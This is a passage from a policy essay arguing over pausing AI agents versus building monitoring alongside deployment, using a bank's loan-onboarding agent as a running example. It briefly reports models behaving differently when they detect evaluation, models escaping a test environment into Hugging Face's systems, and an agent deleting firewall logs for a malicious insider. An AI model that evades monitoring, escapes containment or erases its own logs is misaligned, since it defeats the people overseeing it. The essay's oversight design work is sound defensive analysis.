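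This part of the argument is hard to dispute, but the concern can be met without a long pause. When Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, keeping signed records of tool calls added only milliseconds of delay. A rule that no agent may run without a usable record would address the concern immediately at any bank able to install such software, and the bank would not have to wait for an industry standard.

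### Adding the records afterwards

Signal's experience with Recall shows how adding safeguards after deployment can go wrong. To keep Recall from capturing chats, Signal's developers had to use a copy-protection setting, the kind that stops people from recording films on Netflix. Tiwari, who compared the fix to a bandage on a bullet wound, said in the talk that it was the only option documented for an app like theirs. The setting interferes with screen sharing and with the screen readers that some disabled people rely on, and a Windows update could undo it.

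Banks have a similar problem. Their login systems treat anyone who enters the password as the customer, so they can't tell the customer from an agent using the customer's password, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. If agents had been given identifiers before deployment, a bank could have let an agent in under its own name with fewer permissions. Now it has to spot agents by their behaviour, or change its systems while customers are already using them. A firm that buys its agents may not be able to refit them at all. JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, that overseeing an outside supplier's agent can depend on what the supplier is able and willing to reveal.

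The argument holds only if adding records later costs much more than building them in from the start, and these sources describe cases without giving or comparing costs. Aegis also weakens the argument, since a checkpoint between an agent and its tools does not require anyone to rebuild the agent. Firms also replace agent software so often that a better design may arrive with the next version anyway.

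The cost of adding oversight after deployment is a stronger reason to delay agents that work across organisations than agents that stay inside one. A bank can put a checkpoint around its own agent in a single project, but it cannot do the same for agents its customers bring from elsewhere. And the longer people give agents their passwords, the harder it will be to get them to use agent identifiers instead.

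### Who pays when an agent fails

A firm that weighs an agent's benefits against only its own losses will deploy too early if other people bear part of the harm. Poor records make this worse. Suppose a failure does harm *H* to an outsider, and *p* is the probability that the outsider can prove what happened and who was responsible. The firm's expected liability is then *p* × *H*. Good records raise *p*, so a firm can lower its expected liability by keeping poor ones, unless a court counts the missing evidence against it.

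The banks' new terms show how readily organisations pass the risk on. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo treats every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer and disclaims any duty to monitor the agent, National Law Review reports. JPMorgan Chase has similar terms on authorisation from January 2027. Bank of America tells customers who share their login details that they are responsible for what follows, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #514*. The banks have some reason to refuse liability for agents they didn't choose, deploy or inspect. But customers probably can't inspect the agents either, and some of the people at risk never chose one, such as the loan applicant or anyone who sends a private message to someone whose phone has an agent.

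Economists usually propose solving this kind of problem by making the right party pay, which does not require a pause. FedScoop reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said AI developers should be liable for what they build. Senator Mark Warner wants agents that handle people's money to be subject to duties of care like a trustee's.

There are two replies. The first comes from Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, who has not endorsed this argument for waiting. He said that an AI company could compensate a single victim, but would go bankrupt if its agents emptied millions of accounts, and the victims would get nothing. The second is that liability depends on records, because a court has to find out which agent acted and on whose instructions. Until *p* is reasonably high, a liability rule will not much change what firms expect to pay.

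People and organisations that stand to lose from agents can refuse to deal with them, but only if they recognise the agents and have enough bargaining power. JPMorgan and other banks have refused without any law. Charles Schwab's chief executive says the company blocks unauthorised agents 10 to 20 times a week when they try to move clients' money. A loan applicant, however, has little power to make a bank have a human read her file.

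### Once the agent is earning

The last part of the argument is that a pause with a clear condition for ending it would give firms a stronger financial reason to build monitoring. Suppose an agent brings in $10 million a month, and finishing its monitoring would raise sales by 5%. Finishing it is worth $500,000 a month to a firm that is already selling the agent, but the whole $10 million to a firm that can't sell the agent until the monitoring is done.

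Whittaker gives a reason to think that commercial pressure currently works the other way. AI companies have spent far more than they have earned, and she suspects this partly explains why they deploy systems in ways that would have got an engineer fired for proposing them five years earlier. She has no direct evidence of how any firm made its decisions. Recall is a more concrete case. Security researchers objected so strongly in 2024 that Microsoft delayed it, and when it was released in 2025 it was optional and protected by a biometric login. Tiwari considers those changes insufficient against common malware. Still, Microsoft made them while the product was off the market, though under public criticism and not because a rule required it.

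Critics of waiting can argue that revenue pays for monitoring and that customers demand it. JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board that minimum controls and better information from suppliers could speed up safe adoption, so a supplier that wants the bank's business has a commercial reason to provide them. Supporters of waiting can reply that a large bank can insist on records for its own protection, but nobody negotiates for the people its agents assess.

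A pause also has an incentive problem, because a firm that stands to gain $10 million a month once its monitoring is finished has a strong reason to declare it finished early. The pause would work only if someone independent decided when the monitoring was finished, and independent checking is among the least developed parts of the infrastructure.

### Limiting the agent instead

All five points assume that an unobserved agent can do serious harm. An operator could build an agent that can't do serious harm, which would make monitoring secondary. Robinhood's accounts for agents isolate the customer's funds, set limits and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. If such an account holds $500 and cannot borrow, the customer can lose no more than that, whether or not anyone reads the trace. Several banks that block outside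 agents still let customers share read-only data with other services. Mitchell and colleagues also emphasize limits, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks.

This is probably the best objection to the case for waiting, and it succeeds when only small sums of money are at stake. Supporters of waiting can reply that somebody has to check that the limits hold, and that a kill switch is of little use to a person who doesn't know when to press it. Whittaker adds that companies will be under pressure to loosen the limits, because an agent confined to email is a much narrower product than the general assistant they advertise.

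Limits on access also prevent some kinds of harm better than others. Read-only access prevents an agent from moving money, but the onboarding agent can do damage without moving any. Even if the bank took away its email, payment tools and internet connection, and let it only read an application and write a risk rating, the agent could still attach the wrong credit file to a woman's application, and she would still lose the loan.

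## The case for building it while agents are in use

Srikumar and Nguyen would have the bank start monitoring that agent closely now, and they do not ask it to withdraw the agent in the meantime. They agree with much of the diagnosis behind the case for waiting, and add that regulators already rely on monitoring that firms do not have. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people effectively oversee high-risk systems. But they conclude that firms should start building this monitoring at once, and they use the history of network security to show how.

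### What network security suggests

Companies that moved their operations online had to monitor a growing volume of live traffic and detect intruders in it. They had decades to develop shared tools and standards and to learn what to log. Srikumar and Nguyen want firms to copy two practices from that period, sampling (through protocols such as NetFlow) and concentrating monitoring where the risk is highest.

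An agent that summarises meeting notes needs far less attention than one that runs compliance checks on a loan application. At present, engineering budgets tend to determine how much each agent gets, which Srikumar and Nguyen liken to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. A bank could rank its agents by risk without waiting for an industry-wide trace format.

Other software offers a similar precedent. Rao and colleagues note that by 2008 developers were settling on DevOps, a common practice that builds automated testing and monitoring into a program's whole life. They caution that such tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

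These precedents show that engineers can work out how to monitor systems that are already running. They don't show that this was cheaper than waiting, because the internet's growth was never paused for comparison. The analogy is also weakened by Srikumar and Nguyen's own point that there will not be decades to prepare for agents. They take this as a reason to hurry, but it could also be a reason to slow deployment to gain time. They also write that monitoring built after a breach always costs more than monitoring built in advance. If so, a bank has a reason to finish building the monitoring for its riskiest agents before it deploys them. The bank can use a risk ranking to decide which agent to work on first, but not to decide what to do with that agent until the work is done.

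### Preparing for more capable agents

Chan and colleagues want people to start building agent infrastructure before agents become much more capable. They doubt that training agents to behave well will be enough, just as roads need traffic lights, roundabouts and emergency lanes as well as trained drivers. They also expect infrastructure to make agents more useful. HTTPS, which secures the connection between a browser and a website, made possible an online market worth trillions of dollars. A reliable way to tie an agent's actions to a user could likewise make people willing to deal with agents. Browsers warn users about sites without HTTPS, and a certification system could warn people and other agents about agents that lack certain safeguards.

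The strongest reason Chan and colleagues gave in 2025 for starting early concerns agent channels, separate entrances through which agents would use an online service. If malicious code spread among agents, the service could close that entrance and leave the human one open. At the time, agents struggled with web pages designed for people, so an easier route would have attracted them. Once agents can use ordinary pages well, their operators have less reason to switch. The chance to attract them may already be shrinking, since some agents present themselves to websites much as an ordinary browser does.

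Chan and colleagues think infrastructure for abilities that agents still lack, such as negotiating complex agreements with one another, could come later. Their reasons leave open whether agents should stay in use in the meantime, and someone who wanted a pause could treat the same list as the work to do during it. But Chan and colleagues invite developers and service providers to start building and experimenting, which is easier while agents are in use.

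### Officials and sellers who take this view

The US government's version of this case starts with concern about adoption. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, warns that innovators may face a fragmented market and "stunted adoption" if people lack confidence in agents and agents cannot work together. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

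A related NIST project on agent identity received more than 600 responses to a concept paper and published ten design principles in October, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and a tamper-evident record of its actions that it could not alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. Through the project, NIST will study real deployments, write detailed instructions based on what it learns, and share its findings with standards bodies.

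Singapore puts more weight on limits. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), tells organisations to restrict an agent's tools and access at the planning stage and to test it before deployment. It also recommends introducing agents gradually and monitoring them continuously, because agents adapt and their surroundings change, so nobody can test every outcome in advance. Organisations can control their exposure by choosing who uses an agent and which tools and systems it can reach. A bank, for example, might first give its onboarding agent to experienced loan officers and connect it only to lower-risk internal systems. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes the approach as guardrails that leave "space for innovation".

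Companies that sell monitoring tools also argue for building them while agents are in use, and they profit both from the spread of agents and from worry about them. Monte Carlo, one such company, surveyed 260 engineers and managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and 64% thought their organisation had deployed agents faster than their teams felt fully prepared to support. Sekuj (2026), who presents the survey in *New Monte Carlo Research*, nevertheless writes that "we are not arguing for a slowdown" and recommends investment in tracing and visibility.

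Monte Carlo would gain customers from a short pause that ended when each firm had installed tracing, but a long pause would leave it with fewer agents to monitor.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of Mitiga, a security company, similarly advises firms to list every agent they have deployed, with its owner, its access and the model it runs on. Where a supplier holds the agent's trace, the customer can still monitor the agent through the logs of the customer's own login and cloud systems. A bank could start on that immediately. The commercial interests of companies that sell monitoring products are a better reason to doubt their figures than to dismiss their arguments, since people with no such product to sell make the same arguments.

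### Learning what to record

The first argument for keeping agents in use is that designers learn what to record from real traces. At the bank, nobody may think to log birth dates until the agent handles two applicants with the same name. Rao and colleagues explain why tests before release cannot fully replace real traces. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use, and an AI system may respond differently to the same input each time. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, and may behave differently when they do.

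This is a good argument for testing agents on real inputs, but it supports wide deployment only for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in every 1,000 tasks, about 3,000 tasks give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A bank with 100 agents doing 50 tasks a day each would do that many within a day. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the same bank would need about 60 days. The bank could also have the agents rate real applications while loan officers decide without seeing the ratings. That would produce realistic traces without causing any applicant to be refused a loan, though it would not show how officers respond to the agents' advice.

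The bank also learns nothing from a failure until somebody notices it. In the Monte Carlo survey, engineers were more likely to learn of a problem from a customer complaint (52%) or manual investigation (42%) than from automated detection. Even after they learned of a problem, a trace without the birth-date field would not help them much. So anyone who wants to learn from deployment needs a usable minimum record from the first day, and that requirement is already a condition on use.

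### Standards need users

People who write standards need to know what the standards are for. NIST's AI centre asked for examples of agent deployments and of how organisations had managed their risks, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. Singapore revised its framework four months after launching it. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that the revision drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, among others. The new material covers problems such as agents bought from third parties and people trusting automated systems too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

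Like agent identifiers, protocols for communication between agents are of little use until many parties adopt them. Chan and colleagues therefore expect developers with large existing networks to have an advantage over smaller developers with better designs. Google, for instance, introduced its own protocol with large enterprises as partners.

The same effect can make a bad standard very hard to replace. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell one another which routes they can offer, and the original protocol gives them no way to verify those claims. In 2008 a Pakistani provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have still been slow to adopt a version that lets them verify the claims. Someone who favors waiting can cite this as an example of what happens when a system is widely used before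 its design is ready.

Users can also make a standard worse. A dominant company, for example, may prefer identifiers that its competitors' systems cannot read. The people whom agents assess, such as loan applicants, are less likely to take part at all, because they have no deployments to write up as case studies. Standards bodies do need deployments to study, but Singapore's experience suggests that a few dozen companies can supply a good deal of material. A pause that exempted supervised trials would still allow companies to supply it.

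### What waiting postpones

NIST notes that agents already write code, manage calendars and shop, and Singapore's ministry expects them to free employees from repetitive work. Chan and colleagues write that a personal agent could help people make difficult choices, such as which insurance to buy or which school to attend. A pause would delay these benefits, and those who lost out would be hard to identify because people rarely complain about a service they were never offered.

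How much is lost in a pause depends on the size of the measured benefits and the scope of the pause. A bank that stops using agents to rate loan applications can still use them for meeting notes. A pause also postpones many benefits without destroying them, though the delay still affects someone who needed a faster loan decision this month. The gains and losses from using agents may also fall on different people, as when a bank saves money on onboarding but an applicant is harmed by a wrong rating.

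Early deployment can also create rework, which reduces its value. In the Monte Carlo survey, 70% of the engineers who said they had deployed agents too fast expected to rebuild significant parts of systems already in use. If NIST is right that lack of confidence holds back adoption, some of the benefits will also be delayed until the infrastructure is built, so building it is urgent whether or not deployment is paused.

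### Where the work goes instead

If careful firms pause, work may move to tools that nobody monitors. If the bank withdraws its onboarding agent, busy employees might paste applications into agents on their personal accounts, or customers might go to a lender that still uses an agent. Sekuj warns that pausing while others continue will have its own consequences for an organisation. Chan and colleagues point out that barriers that discourage useful adoption may not stop motivated criminals. They add that no intermediary can monitor an agent run on a private machine, so outsiders would have to rely on incident reports from the people and systems it deals with.

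None of these sources measures how much work would move, but it is possible to say how much would have to. Suppose the bank's agent produces hidden failures in a fraction *q*₁ of its tasks, and a share *s* of those tasks moves to tools with a hidden-failure rate of *q*₂. Leaving aside mistakes by the people who take over the rest, the pause increases hidden failures only if

*s* × *q*₂ > *q*₁.

If a pause moved a quarter of the work to other tools, those tools would have to be more than four times as harmful for the pause to increase total harm. That is plausible when the bank has excellent monitoring and the alternative has none. But only 47% of the engineers in the Monte Carlo survey said they could easily trace their systems from end to end when something went wrong. The argument is therefore strongest for firms that already monitor their agents well, and a pause that lasted only until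 agents could be observed would end first for those firms. A rule that covered every lender would also stop customers from moving to a less careful one, though it would do little to stop employees from using AI through personal accounts.

### Finding the agents

An authority can't enforce a pause without knowing where the agents are. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) found that governments have little information about how people use AI or what effects it has. Even operators can be unaware of what their agents are doing. In the Monte Carlo survey, 63% of the engineers who said they had deployed too fast had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they did not know about. Identifiers and activity records would help an authority find agents, but they are among the tools that would have to be in place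 before the pause could end.

A government does not need a list of every agent to tell a supplier to stop selling one or a bank to stop using one. Stein and colleagues explain that the companies that host AI models receive and process usage data, so they are an obvious place to apply a rule. Private machines are harder to reach, because some developers publish their models for anyone to download. With hosting spread over many small operators, authorities would struggle to collect data at scale.

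The difficulty also affects building oversight alongside deployment. If a regulator cannot find a bank's agents, it cannot check whether the bank is building ways to monitor them. This is a reason to develop identifiers early, whether or not one supports a pause.

### No date and no penalty

Supporters of a pause object that a plan to build the infrastructure "in parallel" sets no deadline for finishing it and no penalty for missing one. Srikumar and Nguyen are confident that firms will build it, and ask only whether they will start now or wait until a high-profile failure forces them to. But many failures never become public, and one wrongly rejected loan applicant is unlikely to change how an industry keeps records.

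The official programmes do not fill this gap. NIST promised guidelines "in the months ahead" but set no deadline for firms to follow them, and Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* expects the agency to coordinate instead of imposing rules. In October NIST and two US security agencies issued ten practices for incidents involving agents. These are also voluntary and concern training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary too, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions. That accountability does little for an applicant who cannot prove what happened because the bank kept poor records.

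Stein and colleagues, who favour monitoring after deployment, say that monitoring and follow-up "do not happen by default". They warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. Chan and colleagues are also unsure that the market will provide enough oversight. They note that major social media companies have not given users a way to reduce sensational content, perhaps because such content brings in advertising revenue. An AI company could likewise hesitate to let users restrict an agent's purchases.

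Even steady work on monitoring may not be enough if the number of agents grows faster than the capacity to monitor them. If firms can properly monitor half of their deployments today, and monitoring capacity grows by 50% a year while deployments double, the monitored share would fall to 37.5% after one year and about 28% after two.

Supporters of parallel development can answer by adding a deadline and a penalty. Stein and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting where governments need safety-critical information. They note that the EU's AI Act includes duties to monitor some systems after they reach the market and to report serious incidents. They also describe how the US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines already in use and can require new warnings or remove a product from sale. This precedent only partly supports parallel development, because the agency must also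 approve a new drug before it goes on sale.

The penalty would have to be large to match the incentive a pause creates. In the earlier example, finishing the monitoring was worth $10 million a month to a firm under a pause and $500,000 a month to one already selling its agent, so a regulator would have to fine the second firm $9.5 million for every month of delay.

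## Letting agents do only what can be watched

Conditional deployment can also create that incentive. A regulator could leave the firm's agent in use but forbid actions that nobody can yet reconstruct or undo. Suppose $6 million of the agent's $10 million a month comes from low-risk work such as drafting summaries, and the rest depends on actions the firm can't yet monitor. Finishing the monitoring would then be worth at least $4 million a month to the firm, and its customers would keep the summaries in the meantime.

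Supporters of this position judge each action separately, so an agent can start work before the infrastructure is complete. An agent can also lose its permission to act. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent can perform an action and has legitimate access, but current evidence no longer justifies letting it act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, and permissions that change with the risk in fields such as healthcare. Both kinds would end automatically if the agent stopped meeting the required standard.

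### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The best-known official version of this position is the guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published on 1 May 2026. The agencies tell organisations to limit agents to "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until standards mature, they rank resilience, reversibility and containment above efficiency, so an agent should stop and hand uncertain cases to a person. Read strictly, the advice would rule out the bank's onboarding agent, because credit files are sensitive.

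The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies explain their identity requirements with an imagined procurement agent. An organisation gives the agent wide access to finances, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. Because the agent's identity is trusted, the logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to notice. To prevent this, the agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys. The organisation would keep a register of approved agents, refuse any agent not on it, issue credentials that expire when the job ends, and check permission again at every request.

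The agencies want logging switched on by default, covering an agent's inputs, outputs, internal steps and exchanges with other agents. They say agents should not be able to write to the logs, and a human should approve any request to delete them. In another of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies acknowledge that full logs are large and repetitive, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

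The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. A person should approve any high-impact action in advance, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Agreement among agents is weak evidence if they all run on the same model, since they may share the same fault.

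These rules for high-impact actions seem to conflict with the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The agencies probably mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access in phases, because they also recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's autonomy.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent body of the Australian centre, said this more plainly on 24 July. It was responding to an OpenAI test, run with safeguards deliberately switched off, in which AI models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The directorate encouraged organisations to keep adopting agents, but to begin with lower-risk uses and increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". Neither document is binding, and neither gives a way to measure maturity. Three groups of researchers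 have proposed procedures that would make the idea more exact.

### Starting with the trace

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) offers a checklist for organisations that want to put an agent into a core business process, such as a bank's loan approvals. The first item is a system for capturing traces, because many failures never show in an agent's final output. A bad decision at step 7 of a task, for example, may have no visible effect until step 50.

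Before launch, the bank would work through five steps:

1. Record the agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations in a form that staff can search.
2. Have lending experts read a sample of traces and list the ways this particular agent fails.
3. Set measurable standards for correctness, safety and compliance.
4. Run the whole process in a copy of the real environment, and check the side effects (such as changed database records) as well as the final answer.
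5. Decide which decisions a human must review beforehand, which a human can review afterwards and which the agent can take alone, and prepare a way to undo its actions.

In early use, the bank would set alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and match customers' complaints to the relevant traces. Later it would use the traces to improve the agent and would report how thoroughly it had tested the agent.

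The checklist would have caught the missing birth date only if an expert had thought of it in the second step. Huo and colleagues also suggest keeping traces for at least as long as the rollout lasts, which may be too short for an applicant who complains six weeks after a decision. A larger gap, which they acknowledge, is that there is no accepted measure of when an agent has been tested enough. Teams rely on their own judgment, and in open-source agent projects only 7% to 8% of tests cover qualities such as security, privacy or resilience. A bank could therefore complete the whole checklist after quite shallow tests.

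### Testing the agent and its reviewers together

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the company Scale AI, replace some of that judgment with statistics in *READY or Not*. Their method tests an agent together with an oversight policy, a rule for when a human steps in. If an agent is right 80% of the time, it matters a great deal whether anyone can pick out the 20% it gets wrong and send those cases to a person.

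Their trial used audits of past hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. The method has three phases:

1. The agent works through a set of cases, and the evaluators save its traces and mark its verdicts against reference answers.
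2. Using half of the cases, the evaluators choose a confidence threshold. The agent's verdict stands if its confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise the case goes to a human. They pick the threshold that needs the least human review while meeting a reliability target with some margin.
3. They freeze the threshold and test it on the other half. The agent qualifies only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

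The reliability of the agent and its reviewers together is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*,

where *c* is the share of cases the agent handles alone, *a* is its success rate on those cases, and *h* is the reviewers' success rate on the rest.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 cases with a reliability target of 76%. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a human, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. GLM-5.2 tied for the highest accuracy on its own but did not qualify, because its estimated reliability with review was 76.2% with a lower bound of 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and it qualified only by sending every case to a human.

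The weakest part of the trial is *h*, because nobody actually reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. They cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also calculate how accurate reviewers would have to be for a policy to qualify. Sonnet 5's policy would need reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna's would need 89%. A bank could compare its loan officers' accuracy with a figure like that.

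A target of 76% would also be far too low for loan decisions. Sonnet 5 beat the target with an estimated reliability of 85.6%, but the formula implies that about 11 cases in every 100 were wrong and would never have reached a human. A higher target would leave the agents little to do, since at 85% every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people. Even at Sonnet 5's lower referral rate, a bank whose agents did 5,000 tasks a day would need 1,480 reviews, or about 123 staff hours at five minutes each. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes rules for high-risk agents that explicitly count human review capacity, so that an operator cannot promise more review than its staff can do.

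### Signed evidence for each risky action

A good average says little about whether the next action is safe. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions control powerful people. Nobody monitors a doctor's thoughts, but a pharmacist will not hand over a controlled drug without certain proofs. In the proposed system, an agent can plan however it likes but has no power of its own to carry out designated high-risk actions. It has to go through a gate:

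1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. The gate gives that request a random identifier and returns a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent collects attestations from independent services. Each service confirms one fact and signs it together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't forge the evidence or reuse it for another request.
3. The gate checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, it refuses.
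4. If the request passes, the gate carries out the action or issues a narrow permit for it, and adds the decision and the evidence to a tamper-evident log.

Before putting new software into service, for example, an agent might need signed proof that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two people approved the change, and that a scan found no serious security flaws. Before prescribing a controlled drug, it would need proof of a valid licence and of a check for dangerous interactions with other drugs. A monitor that sees only the agent's own activity can't establish these facts, because other organisations hold the records.

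As with signed logs, a signed fact can be false. It can also change before the agent acts, though short expiry times make this less likely. Collecting several attestations takes time, and Salfeld-Nebgen considers the method unsuitable for large numbers of routine actions. So far the method is a proof of concept, with no results from real use.

### The onboarding agent's permissions

The three designs can work together at the bank. For each action *x*, the bank lists the evidence *E*(*x*) that it requires. If *E* is the evidence available and still valid at that moment, the gate allows the action only if

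*E*(*x*) ⊆ *E*,

meaning that nothing on the list is missing. Some actions need only a working trace. Others also need signatures or a person's approval, and the gate refuses any action whose evidence nobody can yet supply. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds a useful requirement, which is to record the rule that authorised each action along with the evidence for it.

One possible set of permissions is:

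| Action | Permission at launch | What would widen it |
|---|---|---|
| Check an application for missing pages, or draft a summary of it | Runs freely, with a full trace | Nothing further needed |
| Attach a credit file to an application | Needs signed birth dates from the identity-checking firm and the credit bureau, which must match | No change, since the check is worth keeping |
| Give an applicant a risk rating | A loan officer checks the underlying file before using any rating | Tests on unseen cases with real officers, repeated for each district |
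| Reject an application | Refused | An independent audit of stored traces that finds no unexplained bias, and a quick way to reopen a case |
| Email a credit file outside the bank | Refused | An agent identifier that shows who is receiving it, plus human approval, because the bank can't recall the file |
| Change its own permissions or delete log entries | Refused | Nothing |

These rules would probably have protected the woman with the common name. When the agent asked to attach the other person's credit file, the two signed birth dates would have differed, so the gate would have held the application for an officer. But the bank would need the bureau to agree to sign. Until it did, the bank could compare the dates itself, but outsiders would have to trust the bank's result. The check would also fail if the other person shared both her name and her birth date.

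The officer's review of ratings is close to what banks may do already. In the onboarding process that BCG describes, the bank approves or declines credit only after a human has reviewed the agent's evaluation. Deciding when to let some ratings through without a full check is harder. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of ratings were right, the bank would need 299 test cases in a row without an error. An average for the whole bank could still hide harsh ratings in one district. To show the same for each of 20 districts, the bank would need about 6,000 cases.

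The bank must also be able to take permissions away. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent gain authority slowly, after several good scores in a row, and lose it at once when its score drops sharply. The proposal has so far been tested in only 100 simulated runs. It also won't detect an agent that deteriorates in a way the score doesn't measure.

Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, describe how that can happen. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, non-engineers had built an agent that came to handle sensitive work. Nobody could say how the company would find out if it stopped working properly, or who would get the alert. Such an agent can fail even if nobody changes it, because a supplier updates the model or a source document goes out of date. Levy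 and Berger propose writing down the conditions an agent needs in order to work, testing them on a schedule and after every relevant change, and restricting important agents until they pass again. If nobody can verify a condition, they mark it "unknown" and don't count it as a pass. Their prototype gave the expected answer in six scenarios they wrote themselves.

Chatrath and colleagues likewise require a new test after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of cases it handles. This is sensible but could be expensive. If the bank's supplier changed the model every month, the bank would have to repeat its 6,000 cases every month or go back to checking every rating.

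### When the risk levels are wrong

All of this depends on somebody deciding in advance which actions are risky. Salfeld-Nebgen leaves that decision to each organisation. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, gives some help by listing changes that make a tool more dangerous. The risk grows when the tool lets an agent act as well as read, it works in an open environment, the stakes are high, people use it widely, or an AI system wrote it. A bank can check for these features without predicting a particular failure.

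But an action can become riskier after launch even if the software stays the same. Suppose the bank had classed the risk rating as low-risk because it was only advice to an officer who would make the decision. That would be true as long as the officers read the files. If they got busy and began to approve whatever the agent suggested, the rating would become the decision, while the bank's table would still list it as advice. Similarly, in the Five Eyes guidance's example of a procurement agent, the attacker got in through a tool that everyone had considered low-risk.

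Refusing by default protects the bank against actions nobody thought of, but it doesn't help when someone puts an action in the wrong class. The best safeguard is to keep full traces of the low-risk actions too, so the bank can discover the mistake and move the action to a stricter class. A firm also has a financial reason to call an action low-risk, so an outsider should review the classes.

This objection also counts against every other position except a complete halt. Srikumar and Nguyen would have firms rank their agents by risk to decide what to monitor first, and a pause limited to the riskiest uses would need the same ranking. But a wrong classification does more damage under conditional deployment than under Srikumar and Nguyen's approach, because it can remove the human check as well as reduce the monitoring.

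### Small steps that add up

Even with correct risk levels, permitted steps can do harm in combination, as Tallam pointed out. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could break a harmful goal into steps that each pass the gate. Such harm can also occur without bad intent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may chain actions in unexpected ways and turn minor errors into major ones. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) reports that add-on skills that looked safe when tested individually often led to harm when agents used them together.

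At the bank, the onboarding agent might copy a line from a credit file into the notes for a meeting, and a scheduling agent might then send those notes in an invitation to someone outside. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) checks each action against what has already happened in the session, including where the data came from, so the gate could stop the invitation because its text came from a credit file. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) is stricter and allows a chain of tools to do only what the rules for every tool in it permit. Permissions can only shrink as the chain gets longer, so an agent with a long and varied task might be unable to finish it.

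Neither method deals with harm that builds up across thousands of separate sessions. The bank can reverse one bad rating easily, but reversing 2,000 of them is a large project, and by then some of the applicants will have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms. One remedy is to limit how many actions the agents may take between checks. If each failure costs $500, the evidence supports a failure rate of no more than 1%, and the bank will accept an expected loss of $10,000 between checks, it can allow

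10,000 / (0.01 × 500) = 2,000 actions.

Agents that do 5,000 tasks a day would use up that allowance in less than half a day. If the bank had evidence for a failure rate of 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 error-free test cases, the allowance would rise to 20,000 actions, or four days of work. The checks would have to compare many traces at once to catch a skew against one district.

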